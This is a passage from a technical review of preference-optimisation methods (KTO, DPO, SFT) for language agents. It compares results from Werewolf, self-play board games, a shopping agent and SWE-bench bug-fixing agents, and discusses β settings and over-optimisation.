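The second row is close to what Bansal and colleagues did with the shopping agent, because KTO trained on other players' attempts that SFT had already used. In Werewolf this lowered the win rate by about 12 points. This supports the idea that the teacher's runs were a poor choice for the shopping agent, although a game of deception is very different from a product search.

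Variety in the training data also mattered. The model that had played only against copies of itself had learned to beat that kind of opponent. It won 62% of its games against the SFT model but 29% against an agent that used reinforcement learning to choose its moves. The search agent's data came from several models and included many kinds of fault, and this variety may have given it an advantage over the shopping agent's data, but neither study tested this.

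Ye and colleagues also tried labelling every action in a game by whether the player's team won. SFT averaged 49.6%, KTO with these whole-game labels 45.8%, and KTO with labels on single actions 54.5%. If each pairing of models played 100 games, as in the main tournament, the difference between the two kinds of label is about 2.5 standard errors, which is fairly convincing. The drop from SFT to KTO with whole-game labels is only about one standard error.

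Whole-game labels are especially unreliable in Werewolf because a player can do everything right and lose through a teammate's mistake. A search agent works alone, so the outcome depends more on its own actions, which could explain why labels on whole trajectories did not obviously harm its accuracy.

### Six simpler games

In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) used KTO with step labels on six games, including Connect Four and a simple form of poker. They had Qwen2-7B play against itself and calculated how often each move in each position led to a win. They labeled moves that led to a win more than 50% of the time as good and the rest as bad. They first trained the model to imitate the good moves, then trained it with KTO on both kinds.

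The model's average win rate against four opponents rose from 32.2% before training to 50.1% after training with the full method. A model that imitated every move from its winning games reached 43.5%. Part of that gap comes from choosing better moves to imitate, but Zhang and colleagues also report that KTO did better than imitating the good moves alone. That comparison is closer to the control missing from the search study, although the KTO model also trained for longer. Compared with imitating winning games, the full method raised the win rate at Connect Four from 27.2% to 52.7% but lowered it at tic-tac-toe from 60.5% to 53.1%.

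Self-play gave the best results here, but in Werewolf it did worse than a mixture of opponents. The two findings do not conflict, because Zhang and colleagues compared self-play only with one scripted opponent at a time.

### Training for too long

A model is over-optimised when further training improves its loss but makes its behaviour worse. Bansal and colleagues give this as the reason for the shopping agent's drop to 35.1%. They call the lower β "tighter", but lowering β loosens the restraint on the model. The push against a bad run falls to half its initial strength when

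β · (z₀ − r) ≈ 1.76

With the reference point at zero, this happens at a log-ratio of −18 if β is 0.1, −88 if β is 0.02, and −176 if β is 0.01. When β is 0.01, KTO keeps pushing hard against runs that are already extremely unlikely, and the squeezing effect described earlier can then move probability to other bad behaviour. The second pass over the data gave this more time to happen. Bansal and colleagues changed both settings at once, so we can't tell from their experiment which one mattered.

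They also monitored how often the agent made a recommendation, and set training to stop if the rate fell below 90%. This seems a sensible precaution given the search agent's timeouts, because accuracy on finished tasks would not show that an agent had started to leave more tasks unfinished.

Repeating the whole cycle too many times can also hurt performance. Zhang and colleagues trained their model in three rounds, each time on games against an earlier version, and its win rate slipped in the third round. They attribute this to overfitting, which may have narrowed the model's range of strategies.

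### Software agents

*SWE-Dev* (Wang, Hou et al., 2025) compared KTO with SFT on successes for agents that fix bugs. On the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, SFT on 2,000 successful trajectories resolved 18.0%, and KTO with 1,800 trajectories resolved 17.2%. The difference is four issues, which could easily be chance. SFT on 2,300 successes resolved 21.2%, so collecting more successes looked more useful than adding failures.

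The good examples for KTO came from DeepSeek-V3, and the bad ones came from both DeepSeek-V3 and the model being trained. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model's own failures added noise and that the good examples lacked variety. The first suspicion conflicts with the softmax arithmetic, which implies that bad examples are more useful when the model itself produces them. The mixture of sources may be the problem, because if many of the bad runs came from the model being trained, that model could lower its KTO loss by learning to write like DeepSeek-V3 without learning what makes a fix work. Wang and colleagues tested neither explanation.

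Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, changed DPO and KTO to keep a coding agent's attempts varied. Their agents first imitate a teacher and then train on whole trajectories that unit tests have labelled. The new losses add a reward for variety, with strength λ, to the usual restraint towards the reference model, with strength γ. In theory, the best model then satisfies

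p(y | x) ∝ p_ref(y | x)^(γ/(γ+λ)) · e^(reward/(γ+λ))

Suppose the reference model gives one correct fix a probability of 0.40 and another 0.10. With λ at zero, as in ordinary DPO, the first fix stays four times as likely as the second, but with λ equal to γ, it is only twice as likely. Yu and colleagues report that their versions clearly outperform standard DPO and KTO when the agent makes several attempts and a program selects the best one. Making several attempts suits bug fixing, where the agent can discard a bad patch, better than it suits changing a customer's booking.

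None of these experiments compares KTO with SFT on customer service. The closest is Tang's small gain from DPO on τ²-bench.
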